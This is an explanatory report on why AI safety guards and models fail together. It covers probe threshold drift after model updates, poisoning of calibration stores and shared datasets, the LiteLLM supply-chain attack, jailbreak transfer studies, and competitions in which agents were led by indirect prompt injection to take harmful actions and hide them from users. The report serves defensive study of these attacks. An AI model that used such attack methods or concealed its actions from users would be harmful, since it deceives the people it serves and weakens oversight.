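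Upgrading also opens gaps. Llama Guard 2 flagged 60% of items that break European privacy law, the 8B Llama Guard 3 flagged 25% and Llama Guard 4 flagged 3%. Llama Guard 4 also scored slightly below its predecessor on hate speech, a core category for any guard. If many companies upgraded in the same month, their guards would all become better at catching misinformation and worse at catching privacy violations.

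An upgrade may also change what the labels mean. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) left successive Llama Guard releases out of its main comparisons because Meta had changed the harm categories between them. A company whose software acts on the old category codes has to rewrite that software before upgrading, which is a good reason to delay.

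Shire and Kim themselves studied the reverse case, in which the safeguard stays the same and the language model beneath it changes. Their safeguards were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) rather than the text. Probes need little extra compute because the language model has already done most of the computation. Shire and Kim cite researchers who say their work informed the use of probes in Google's Gemini.

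Each test used a probe trained on one version of a public model, with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The same probe and threshold were then applied to the next version. The 18 tests covered 16 updates, two of which were tested with a second dataset as well. In ten tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one test, on an update to a 7B chat model from Mistral, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%.

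Eight of the ten increases came from the first group of nine tests, nearly all of which compared a base model with its chat version. The second group mostly compared successive chat models, which is the kind of update a company is more likely to receive, and the probe went wrong in three of that group's nine tests. The groups also differed in data and input format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

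A common quality check would not have detected any of this. It measures how often a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, and that figure changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. If every student's exam mark rises by ten points, the ranking stays the same but more students clear a fixed pass mark. The probes' scores shifted in a similar way, although their spread also changed.

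Shire and Kim found a simple repair in running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. In the first group, this returned the false alarm rate to its target every time, with no new labelling. But the store then becomes a weak point. When they replaced ten of its 1,000 prompts with harmful ones chosen for their high scores, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

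Guards that read text, such as Llama Guard, don't have this fault, because their scores don't depend on another model's activations. They can still become less accurate when the models they protect start to produce new kinds of text. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contain harmful detail even when the final answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues found that 14 of their 18 guards were most accurate on prompts, less accurate on final answers and least accurate on reasoning. WildGuard's F1 was 86 on prompts but 60 on reasoning. Most existing guards were trained only on prompts and final answers, which probably explains much of the drop. An application that neither shows nor stores the reasoning is less exposed to this weakness.

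### The LiteLLM compromise

Staying on a fixed version sometimes protects people, as it did on 24 March 2026, when an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM is a gateway, software through which an application can reach hundreds of language models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts its downloads at over 95 million a month. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a server unconnected to the company.

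The attacker probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company had not fixed which version of Trivy to use. A compromised version ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process, where every step had access to the passwords for publishing new versions. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to Trivy. The compromised scanner led to compromised releases of LiteLLM's gateway, which then reached its users.

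Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* gives 46. According to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, PyPI blocked them about three hours after the upload. Willison (2026) cites a count of 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes. Some of those were surely made by automated systems, so the number of victims may be much smaller.

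FutureSearch also found 2,337 other packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have allowed a malicious version to be installed. This count excludes packages that depended on LiteLLM only through other packages. Most users of these packages had probably never chosen LiteLLM and may not have known they had it.

The attack did not affect customers who stayed on an earlier release or used LiteLLM's official ready-made image, which specified the exact version of every component instead of fetching the newest. The attacker stole credentials, and LiteLLM reported no change in how any safeguard judged content. But companies that install an open guard from a public site depend on the same kind of supply chain. Staying on a fixed version protects them from a tampered release, but it also keeps the first Llama Guard in use years after Meta replaced it.

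Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait a set period before adopting new versions of the software LiteLLM depends on, which helps only if someone else finds any problems during that time.

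## Safety training data: how one dataset's gaps reach many models

The examples used to train language models on what to refuse and guard models on what to flag are expensive to collect, because someone has to write thousands of harmful requests and judge the answers. Many teams therefore reuse published collections. Five of these are often used to train both models and guards, and they have similarities that aren't obvious from their names.

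### Five datasets and the questions they share

The AI company Anthropic released the oldest, HH-RLHF, in 2022. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and RLHF for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would choose. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports that HH-RLHF has about 160,000 labelled samples. To build the harmlessness part, crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) tried to get harmful answers from a model and marked the more harmful ones. Anthropic also published a red-team set, which contains 38,961 deliberate attacks according to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models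 via Preference Re-ranking* (2025).

Researchers at Peking University built two of the other datasets, described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The Allen Institute for AI made WildGuardMix, described in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). NVIDIA later released Aegis 2.0, described in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). The table's entry on who wrote PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts comes from *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a guard trained partly on that dataset.

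| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the prompts | Who answered | Who labelled | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 160,000 samples | Crowdworkers | Language models | Crowdworkers | No fixed list |
| BeaverTails | 99,734 question-answer pairs | Mostly Anthropic's crowdworkers | Alpaca-7B | More than 70 crowdworkers | 14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 265,000 question-answer pairs | Models, with human checks | Models of the Llama family | People, with help from GPT-4 | 19 |
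| WildGuardMix | 92,000 items | Mostly GPT-4 | GPT-4 and several smaller models | GPT-4 for training, people for the test | 13 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 34,248 samples | Taken from existing collections | Mistral 7B, and Gemma 2 for refusals | 12 people, and three models for answers | 12, plus 9 finer ones |

BeaverTails is usually listed at 333,963 pairs, but that figure counts a pair again for each person who labelled it.

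Four of the five datasets contain prompts from Anthropic. Ji, Liu and colleagues took most of their prompts from Anthropic's red-team set, and Ghosh and colleagues took some of theirs from HH-RLHF. About 11% of WildGuardMix's training items are older prompts written by people, including many from both Anthropic collections. A developer who combines several of these datasets for variety therefore gets some of the same prompts more than once. All five datasets are also mainly in English.

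### How a gap gets in and where it goes

Dataset builders usually start with a list of harms, and whatever is missing from the list tends to be missing from the data. They also borrow from one another's lists. Ghosh and colleagues began with the categories that their own list shared with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and the industry group MLCommons, so a harm missing from all of these lists could not be included at that stage. However, annotators who found no suitable category could describe the harm in their own words, and the team later turned these descriptions into the nine finer categories. Naming those categories in the guard's instructions also made it better at telling safe content from unsafe. When the team examined WildGuardMix, they found little about suicide and self-harm or the sexual abuse of children.

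The wording of the prompts also limits what a model can learn. Ji, Liu and colleagues kept only the opening question of each red-team conversation, about 14 words on average, which leaves out attacks that build up over several messages. Rao and colleagues included disguised requests modelled on tricks from real chats, which they found by searching public logs with OpenAI's moderation service. Tricks that got past the service were therefore less likely to reach the training data, although training on them would improve a guard the most.

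Labels also introduce errors. The crowdworkers used by Ji, Liu and colleagues agreed with one another on 82% of their safe-or-unsafe labels. In a sample of 500 WildGuardMix items, people agreed with GPT-4 82% of the time about whether an answer was harmful. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but consistent ones don't. If GPT-4 always labels a certain kind of fraud as harmless, a model trained on its labels will learn to do the same.

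Such errors can also pass from one dataset to the next. Ghosh and colleagues labelled the answers in Aegis 2.0 by having three open language models vote. They chose the models and their instructions by how well the resulting labels matched WildGuard's. Licence terms kept them from using WildGuard itself. WildGuard was trained on GPT-4's labels, so some of GPT-4's judgments may have reached Aegis 2.0.

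One dataset can also shape two safeguards in the same product. Ji, Liu and colleagues used BeaverTails both to train a guard and to make Alpaca-7B's own answers safer. In the example of ten applications, refusal training was a second barrier behind the shared guard. That barrier is weaker if the guard and the model were trained on the same dataset, because both may have missed the same examples.

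Flawed data can make models too strict as well as too lax. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the HH-RLHF dataset, researchers trained models on several versions of the data. They found that the training could make models refuse harmless requests, to an extent that differed between demographic groups.

### Answers from a borrowed model

Alpaca-7B wrote the answers in the BeaverTails dataset. Stanford researchers built this small model from Meta's LLaMA and trained it on examples generated by OpenAI's models. A single item in BeaverTails can combine a question from Anthropic's crowdworkers, an answer in a style learned from OpenAI's models and a label from Peking University's annotators. A team that trains a guard on BeaverTails takes on the choices of all these organisations, probably without having examined most of them.

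It is unclear whether the link to OpenAI harms safety. Ghosh and colleagues raise it as an obstacle to commercial use but do not measure its effect on guards. The age and size of Alpaca-7B seem a more serious limitation. Its answers in the first release of BeaverTails average 61 words, and a guard trained on them gets few examples of the long, competent answers a current model would write.

Licences may also push companies towards the same data. Ghosh and colleagues class BeaverTails and WildGuardMix as unsuitable for training commercial products and present their own dataset, Aegis 2.0, as the first of its kind that is fully suitable. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, a cautious company without its own data had very little choice.

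### Does mixing datasets fill the gaps?

Developers often combine datasets in the hope that one will cover what another lacks. Li and colleagues trained their guard, GSPR, on about 49,000 examples from six public sources. About 31,000 are prompts from Aegis, WildGuardMix, OR-Bench (a dataset of harmless but alarming questions) and GuardSet-X (the policy benchmark described earlier). The other 18,000 are answers, all from BeaverTails or PKU-SafeRLHF. GSPR therefore learned to judge answers from only two datasets, both from the same university and filled with the output of Llama-family models. Li and colleagues also used only the human resources and education parts of GuardSet-X, leaving out finance and law, where existing guards had done badly.

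A gap in the training data doesn't always carry over to the guard, though. Li and colleagues also tested GSPR on four datasets that were not in its training mix. The version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B labelled 93.1% of items correctly on average, compared with 92.7% for Qwen3-8B without this training. With the older Qwen2.5-7B as the base, training raised accuracy from 86.9% to 92.8%. Much of a guard's ability comes from its base model, so a missing category matters most where the base model is also weak. This gives some protection against narrow data, but guards with the same base model can also share a gap that doesn't come from any of their safety datasets.

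A guard trained on many datasets can still get most of its harmful examples from one. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a guard on about 200,000 examples from more than 55 public datasets. By their published counts, about 104,000 of these examples are harmful, and 70,000 of those come from one collection, WildJailbreak. The work that produced WildJailbreak also produced the method Rao and colleagues used to write the disguised prompts in WildGuardMix. A guard trained on Huang and Zhuang's mix and one trained on WildGuardMix would therefore learn about disguised requests from closely related examples, even though most of their data would differ.

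The best evidence that combining datasets helps comes from *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which compares the prompts in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, MLCommons's AILuminate and a dataset from the company Gretel. The researchers turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and grouped the prompts by distance. The prompts formed six groups, and the datasets were spread unevenly across them. For example, Gretel's prompts were concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. If public datasets differ this much, a developer who combines them should get broader coverage than any one of them offers.

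The finding about WildGuardMix contradicts what Ghosh and colleagues reported, although Ghosh is an author of both papers. GPT-4 named the groups after seeing only a few prompts from each, so a name may not describe everything in its group. Prompt length may also have affected the grouping. The typical WildGuardMix prompt had over 700 characters, while the typical prompts in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate had between 55 and 136. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that Western ideas of harm may have shaped all five datasets. Their method can show that datasets emphasise different harms, but it can't reveal a harm that all five leave out, because there would be no prompts to group.

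### Tampering with a shared dataset

Someone could also create a gap on purpose. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model misbehaves, often only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests may miss the fault because they don't contain the trigger. As with a shared guard, one successful attack works against everyone who uses the dataset.

Spot checks are a weak defence against tampering. If someone planted 100 bad examples among WildGuardMix's 86,759 training items, a random check of 500 items, the number Rao and colleagues used to audit their labels, would have a 56% chance of missing them all. Even a few bad examples can do damage. In the experiment described earlier, ten bad prompts among 1,000 ruined a safeguard's threshold. Staying on a fixed version protected some of LiteLLM's users, but a fixed version of a dataset helps only if it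 predates the tampering.

### Languages and local harms

The clearest shared gap is in languages other than English. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. The language model Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in the relevant countries, with safe and unsafe prompts for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the prompts and reviewed the translations.

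Nearly half of the specialised guards tested had an F1 of 53.1% or less on the African-language prompts. About half of the prompts are unsafe, so guessing would do almost as well. Leading commercial language models did much better, which suggests the problem is the guards rather than the difficulty of the task.

Guards that all score low can still fail on different prompts. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. A guard that flags nearly everything might therefore block an unsafe Hausa prompt that WildGuard misses. That guard would be of little use to Hausa speakers, but the two would not have a common failure in the sense used here.

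Azime and colleagues also provide some evidence that missing data is a cause. When they fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on their own examples, its F1 on African-language prompts rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. The test scenarios were new, but they came from the same process as the training examples, so the model may partly have learned how Grok 3 writes. The experiment supports the idea that data can close such a gap, but it doesn't show that any particular public dataset caused the gap.

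In a larger study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. The configurations were versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, many of them the same model with different randomness settings. In 22 of the 61, however, the failure rate was highest in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, so the result may reflect one developer's models more than differences between languages.

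Zhang and colleagues also found that a single factor explained most of the variation in refusals. A model that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, and they conclude that models use mainly the same mechanism to refuse different kinds of harm. The study doesn't show that models from different developers have this mechanism in common. The same pattern would appear if some models were stricter than others about everything. On a second set of prompts, the result only just passed Zhang and colleagues' threshold.

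If they are right, a missing harm category may matter less than it seems, because training a model to refuse requests about drugs would also help it refuse requests about weapons. But the protection would be incomplete, since Zhang and colleagues still found unexpected failures after allowing for each model's general safety and each language's general difficulty. These failures were concentrated in lower-resource languages and in physical harms such as theft and weapons.

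### Three models that failed on the same prompts

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how often models from different developers fail together. Said and Sani wrote 60 harmful requests based on threats in West Africa, such as local kinds of fraud and home-made guns. They put each request into English and Hausa and into four time frames (past, present, future and a mixture), for a total of 480 prompts. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, all since superseded. All three models gave unsafe answers to the same 200 prompts, or 41.7% of the total.

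| | Share of the 480 prompts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro failed | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1 failed | 61.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus failed | 59.2% |
| All three would fail, if failures were independent | 26.9% |
| All three would fail, if failures were independent within each language and time frame | 31.3% |
| All three failed | 41.7% |
| Most that all three could have failed, given their separate rates | 59.2% |

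Multiplying the three separate failure rates gives 26.9%, or about 129 prompts, so the models failed together about one and a half times as often as independent models would. The wording of the prompts accounts for some of the excess. All the models did badly on requests about the past, which succeeded 84% of the time, and better on requests about the future. Multiplying the failure rates within each of the eight combinations of language and time frame, and then averaging, raises the expected rate of joint failure to 31.3%, which leaves about ten percentage points unexplained.

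Some of the remainder probably comes from the requests themselves. The set includes questions about how students cheat in exams, which many developers might reasonably let a model answer, particularly when the question is about the past. If all three companies chose to allow such answers, their models would "fail" together without sharing a flaw. The same automated grader also scored all three models, so a request it tended to misjudge could count against all of them.

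Said and Sani blame the failures on safety training that concentrates on Western threats. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They had no access to the companies' training data, and their prompts include no comparable set of American or European threats, so it is unclear whether the models failed because the threats were West African or would have failed on any requests worded in these ways. The Hausa results don't settle the matter either, since GPT-5.1 was much less safe in Hausa than in English, but Gemini 3 Pro was slightly safer and Claude 4.5 Opus clearly safer.

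So no one has shown that common training data is the cause. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a given dataset and count how often the models fail on the same prompts. Bommasani and colleagues came close to this with ordinary classifiers, and in those experiments, shared data increased joint failures. Nobody outside the three companies can run this test on their models, but researchers could run it on open models with the five public datasets.

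## Why an attack found on one model works on others

Said and Sani gave three models the same prompts and counted how often all three failed. Researchers who study attack transfer (the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed on) usually start with the attacks that succeeded on one model, the source, run them unchanged on another, the target, and report the share that succeed again. When they test many models, they put the results in a table with a row for each source and a column for each target.

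A row of high numbers means attacks found on that source work on most models, and a column of high numbers means that target is easy to break, whatever the source. The cell where a model's own row and column meet shows how often an attack works again on the model it came from. That figure can be well below 100%, because language models choose their words partly at random. If attacks work again on their source only half the time, a 45% success rate on another model is nearly complete transfer.

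A transfer rate is closely related to the error correlation (ρ). Suppose two models each fail on 5% of a random set of attacks. If their failures are independent, 5% of the attacks that break one will also break the other. If ρ is 0.5, a little over half will. But real studies use attacks that someone designed or selected, which can raise the transfer rate as much as any similarity between the models.

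In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that attacks generated automatically against open models also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Later work found that such attacks transfer much less reliably, and researchers began to ask when and why they do.

### What the similarity of two models predicts

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The study combined 33 known jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A grader scored each reply from 0 (a refusal or a useless answer) to 1 (full help with the harmful request).

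In this study, a jailbreak's strength is the average of its ten scores, and it counts as a success if the highest score is above 0.5. If a model refuses nine times and gives one reply that scores 0.9, the strength is only 0.09, but the jailbreak still counts as a success. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so a study that runs each attack once will miss many successes.

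Angell and colleagues compared pairs of models using 10,000 harmless prompts. A model's activations for a prompt make up its representation of that prompt, and prompts that the model handles similarly get similar representations. For each prompt, the researchers found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in each model. Their similarity score is the number of these neighbours that the two models have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, there are 140 different neighbours in total and the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Two models that picked neighbours at random would score about 0.005. Few of the pairs they tested scored above 0.5.

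They then checked, for every pair of models, how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was always a good predictor when the two models were very similar, but when they were dissimilar it predicted success well for some pairs and poorly for others. Close similarity therefore seems to be enough for strong jailbreaks to transfer, but it isn't required.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with size. However, only six of their models are that large, which makes 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama 70B. They also chose the network depth where the representations best predicted transfer, so the fit would probably be somewhat looser on new models.

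Another difficulty is that the same prompts can succeed on two models simply because some harmful requests are milder than others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports three properties that strongly correlate with the transfer of one kind of automatically generated attack, one of which concerns the request before the attacker adds anything to it.

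Angell and colleagues also deliberately made models more alike by training a student model on a teacher model's answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. They did this with three pairs from different families. The student never saw the teacher's responses to harmful requests, and it also trained on its own refusals so that it would keep declining such requests. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher than before, and the same happened in the other two pairs.

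This experiment is better evidence about causes than the comparison of existing models. Two models from the same family usually have the same developer, similar general training and similar refusal training, so their shared failures could come from any of these. In the experiment, the student's weaknesses moved closer to the teacher's even though it had learned nothing about what the teacher refuses. But the experiment covered only three pairs and one way of training. Training the student on a third model's answers would be a useful addition, because learning from any other model might make its weaknesses more typical.

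If Angell and colleagues are right, attacks transfer between models partly because of general training rather than safety training. Llama, Qwen and Gemma come from different companies but were probably trained on much of the same public text, so they may have learned to group prompts in similar ways. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request as fiction would then work on any model that groups the disguised request with stories.

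In the later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) add that jailbreaks in which the model plays a character transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. They suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit what models have in common, while ciphers exploit the quirks of a single model. Cipher attacks may also transfer less often for a simpler reason, since a model that can't decode the cipher can't give a harmful answer to it.

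### Image attacks that did not transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports a large and mostly unsuccessful attempt to transfer attacks between models. Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. Developers often build them by joining an existing vision model to an existing language model, so two of them can share one of these parts.

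Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 vision-language models. They generated images that got a model to answer harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was made for but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision part or the same language part, and whether or not the language part had received safety training. They also made single images designed to work on eight models at once. These worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

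The exceptions were near-copies of the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues took four models that had started from identical parameters and trained on overlapping data, and used an image to attack one of them. A grader's score for harmful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. When the attacked model had trained on its data three times instead of once, the same image raised the score only to about 40%, against 30% without an attack. Images made to attack eight near-copies of a target usually worked almost as well as possible on the target. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they are not claiming such attacks can never transfer more widely.

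*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes an explanation for why text attacks transfer between models more readily than image attacks. All language models accept the same written words, but each vision-language model has its own way of converting an image into internal numbers. An attack on the shared input can therefore transfer, while an attack on one model's internal numbers works on another model only if that model's numbers are arranged in a similar way. To test this, the researchers attacked the internal representations of text models directly. These attacks broke the models they were made for but failed on others. The researchers also produced image attacks that did transfer to new vision-language models. The conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, treats the alignment of the models' internal geometry as the deciding factor in whether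 attacks transfer.

The image results show that two systems can share a part without failing on the same attack, because their other parts and any further training also affect how they respond. Similarly, a guard fine-tuned from Llama Guard might resist some attacks designed for the original. But those would be text attacks, which seem to transfer more easily than image attacks.

### Two public competitions

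The largest tables of how attacks transfer from source models to target models come from competitions in which people attack AI agents for prize money. The security company Gray Swan AI hosted two of them with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Newer models have since replaced the leading models in both.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition, held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their own rules, for example by showing a user someone else's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks found on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked best on other models, and the easiest targets were o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable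 to the same attacks. The organisers added o3 late in the competition, after participants had had weeks to improve their methods, which may partly explain why attacks found on it worked so well on other models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. In most of the 41 tasks, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

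Dziemian and colleagues then selected up to nine successful attacks for each model and task, 2,679 in total, and ran them on 15 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Four models could not process images, so they received only 2,449 of the attacks.

| Model the attacks had broken | Number of attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% |
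| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | More than 10%, but 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, none on Claude Opus 4.5 |

The weakest targets were Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, on which 53% and 51% of the attacks worked, compared with 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that broke the most robust models worked on nearly all models, while those that broke weak models rarely worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, but didn't work on any of the closed models. Attackers in 2026 evidently could not count on attacks transferring from open to closed models as easily as Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023.

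The percentages in the first row are rough because the 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 are a small sample and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of activity in the competition. Even so, a company that changed models after one of these attacks would have achieved little. The attacks had at least a 50% chance of working again on Opus and a 44% to 81% chance of working on a replacement, even though the replacement would probably have come from a different developer with its own safety training.

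### Do shared safety components explain the transfer?

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* treats the high transfer rates as a sign of shared vulnerabilities and warns of correlated failures across AI systems. The warning is reasonable because the attacks broke many models, but the rates alone don't show that the models share a flawed safety component.

Differences in how robust the models are could produce the same pattern. Suppose attacks come in ten equally common levels of strength, and each model falls to every attack at or above a certain level. A robust model falls to levels 8 to 10 and a weak one to levels 3 to 10. Every attack that breaks the robust model then also breaks the weak one, but only three in eight of the attacks that break the weak model also break the robust one. As with hard cases, the lopsided table that Dziemian and colleagues found could therefore arise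 even if the two developers had nothing in common.

Attacks that transfer more often than their strength and the target's weakness would predict are therefore evidence that the models share a part. The overlap between models from the same developer in the 2025 competition may be an example, although the organisers don't appear to have corrected it for attack strength. The 2026 results are less clear. At most 10% of the attacks found on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on Claude Opus 4.5, from the same developer. That is low, but it could still be higher than the 1% to 5% for attacks found on OpenAI's and xAI's models.

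The way participants work also raises the rates. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for the next. In the 2026 competition, one person submitted all 63 of the nearly identical attacks made from the most widely successful template, which worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. The number of models a template breaks depends partly on how many its inventor tries it on.

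How the attacks were selected also affects how often they transfer. Of all attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% succeeded during the competition, but 45% of the selected attacks succeeded. The selected attacks included 344 that had already broken it, but even if all of those worked again, at least 36% of the attacks taken from other models must have succeeded, four times the rate for ordinary attempts. Similarity between the models would raise the rate, and so would the quality of the selected attacks.

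Participants reusing attacks can't be the whole explanation, because some attacks also worked on models that nobody could attack during the competitions. Gemini 3 Pro was added only for the 2026 reruns, where 16% of the attacks succeeded against it. The 2025 organisers also found that their selected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part. These results could still be due to the strength of the attacks, or to similarities between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, which was the source of more selected attacks than any other model.

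Some apparent transfer is also due to grading mistakes. In one task of the 2025 competition, participants had to get an agent to write French, which its rules forbade. One participant got the agent to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the automatic judge accepted this as a success. A judge that makes this mistake with one model will probably make it with others. The organisers used a stricter judge to select attacks for their benchmark, which should have removed some of these cases.

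Shared guard models cannot explain the 2026 results, because Dziemian and colleagues asked providers to switch off any external classifiers and filters. They measured transfer between the language models themselves. In the example of ten applications behind one guard, this transfer makes the models a weaker second line of defence than they appear, because an attack that gets past the guard and can break the most robust model has a good chance of breaking the others.

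Shared safety data may help explain why attacks transfer between models, but there is little evidence that it does. The companies' training data are mostly private, and the five public datasets described earlier mainly teach models which requests to refuse. An indirect prompt injection instead exploits an agent's failure to tell its user's instructions from text in an email. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the common weakness lies in how developers train models to follow instructions, and much of that training is unrelated to safety. Refusal data could matter more in the 2025 competition, where some tasks involved getting agents to produce prohibited content.

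Models trained on different data could also have similar refusal mechanisms. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a pattern of internal activity from one type of jailbreak and used it to make quite different types less effective. They conclude that jailbreaks with little in common on the surface may exploit the same mechanism inside a model. Their finding is about types of attack, not transfer between models. But if such a mechanism works in much the same way across several models, one good attack could defeat them all, even if their developers used different refusal examples.

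The test suggested earlier for joint failures, which compares models that differ only in their training data, would also show how much safety data contributes to transfer. If safety data contributes little, buying or collecting different refusal data would do little to stop attacks from spreading.

Angell and colleagues doubt that better refusal training can solve the problem, because transfer increased in their experiment without any change in the target model. They recommend external classifiers, which developers can inspect and update separately from the model. This is sensible advice for a single company, but if many companies install the same classifier, they will all rely on it to protect models that already tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

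## What happens when many models use the same defence method

Two teams may start from different models and data but protect their models with the same published technique, and the weaknesses that remain may then be similar. Most of the evidence comes from image models protected with adversarial training, also called robustness training.

In robustness training, developers train a model on attacked inputs until it handles them. For an image classifier, an attacked input is a picture with small changes to its pixels that lead the classifier to give a wrong label, often without a person noticing any difference. Each colour value in a picture lies between 0 and 255, and researchers set a budget, ε, for how far an attack may move each value. With ε = 4, a value of 100 can become anything from 96 to 104. The goal of the training is:

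min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ the change to the picture and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gets the label wrong. The inner step looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss. Developers repeat both steps throughout training, so the model keeps training on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. A model trained this way still fails on some attacks.

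Ordinary image models already share weaknesses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that separately trained classifiers tend to pick up the same fragile patterns in the data, which help predict labels but can be disturbed by a tiny change. The study trained five architectures on images made by attacking one classifier. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the most often fooled by attacks made for the original classifier. Hardening models against attacks makes them rely less on fragile patterns. That could leave them with less in common, or it could push them all towards the same few remaining patterns.

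### Hardened models as sources and targets

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025) tested this on 36 image architectures, each in a standard and a hardened version. To measure transfer, they used small models from four architecture families as sources and larger models from eight families as targets, with both versions of each. They altered 2,000 pictures to attack each source and recorded how many each target still labelled correctly, so lower accuracy means more transfer.

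| Source of the attack | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened models | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard models | 48.1% | 32.9% |

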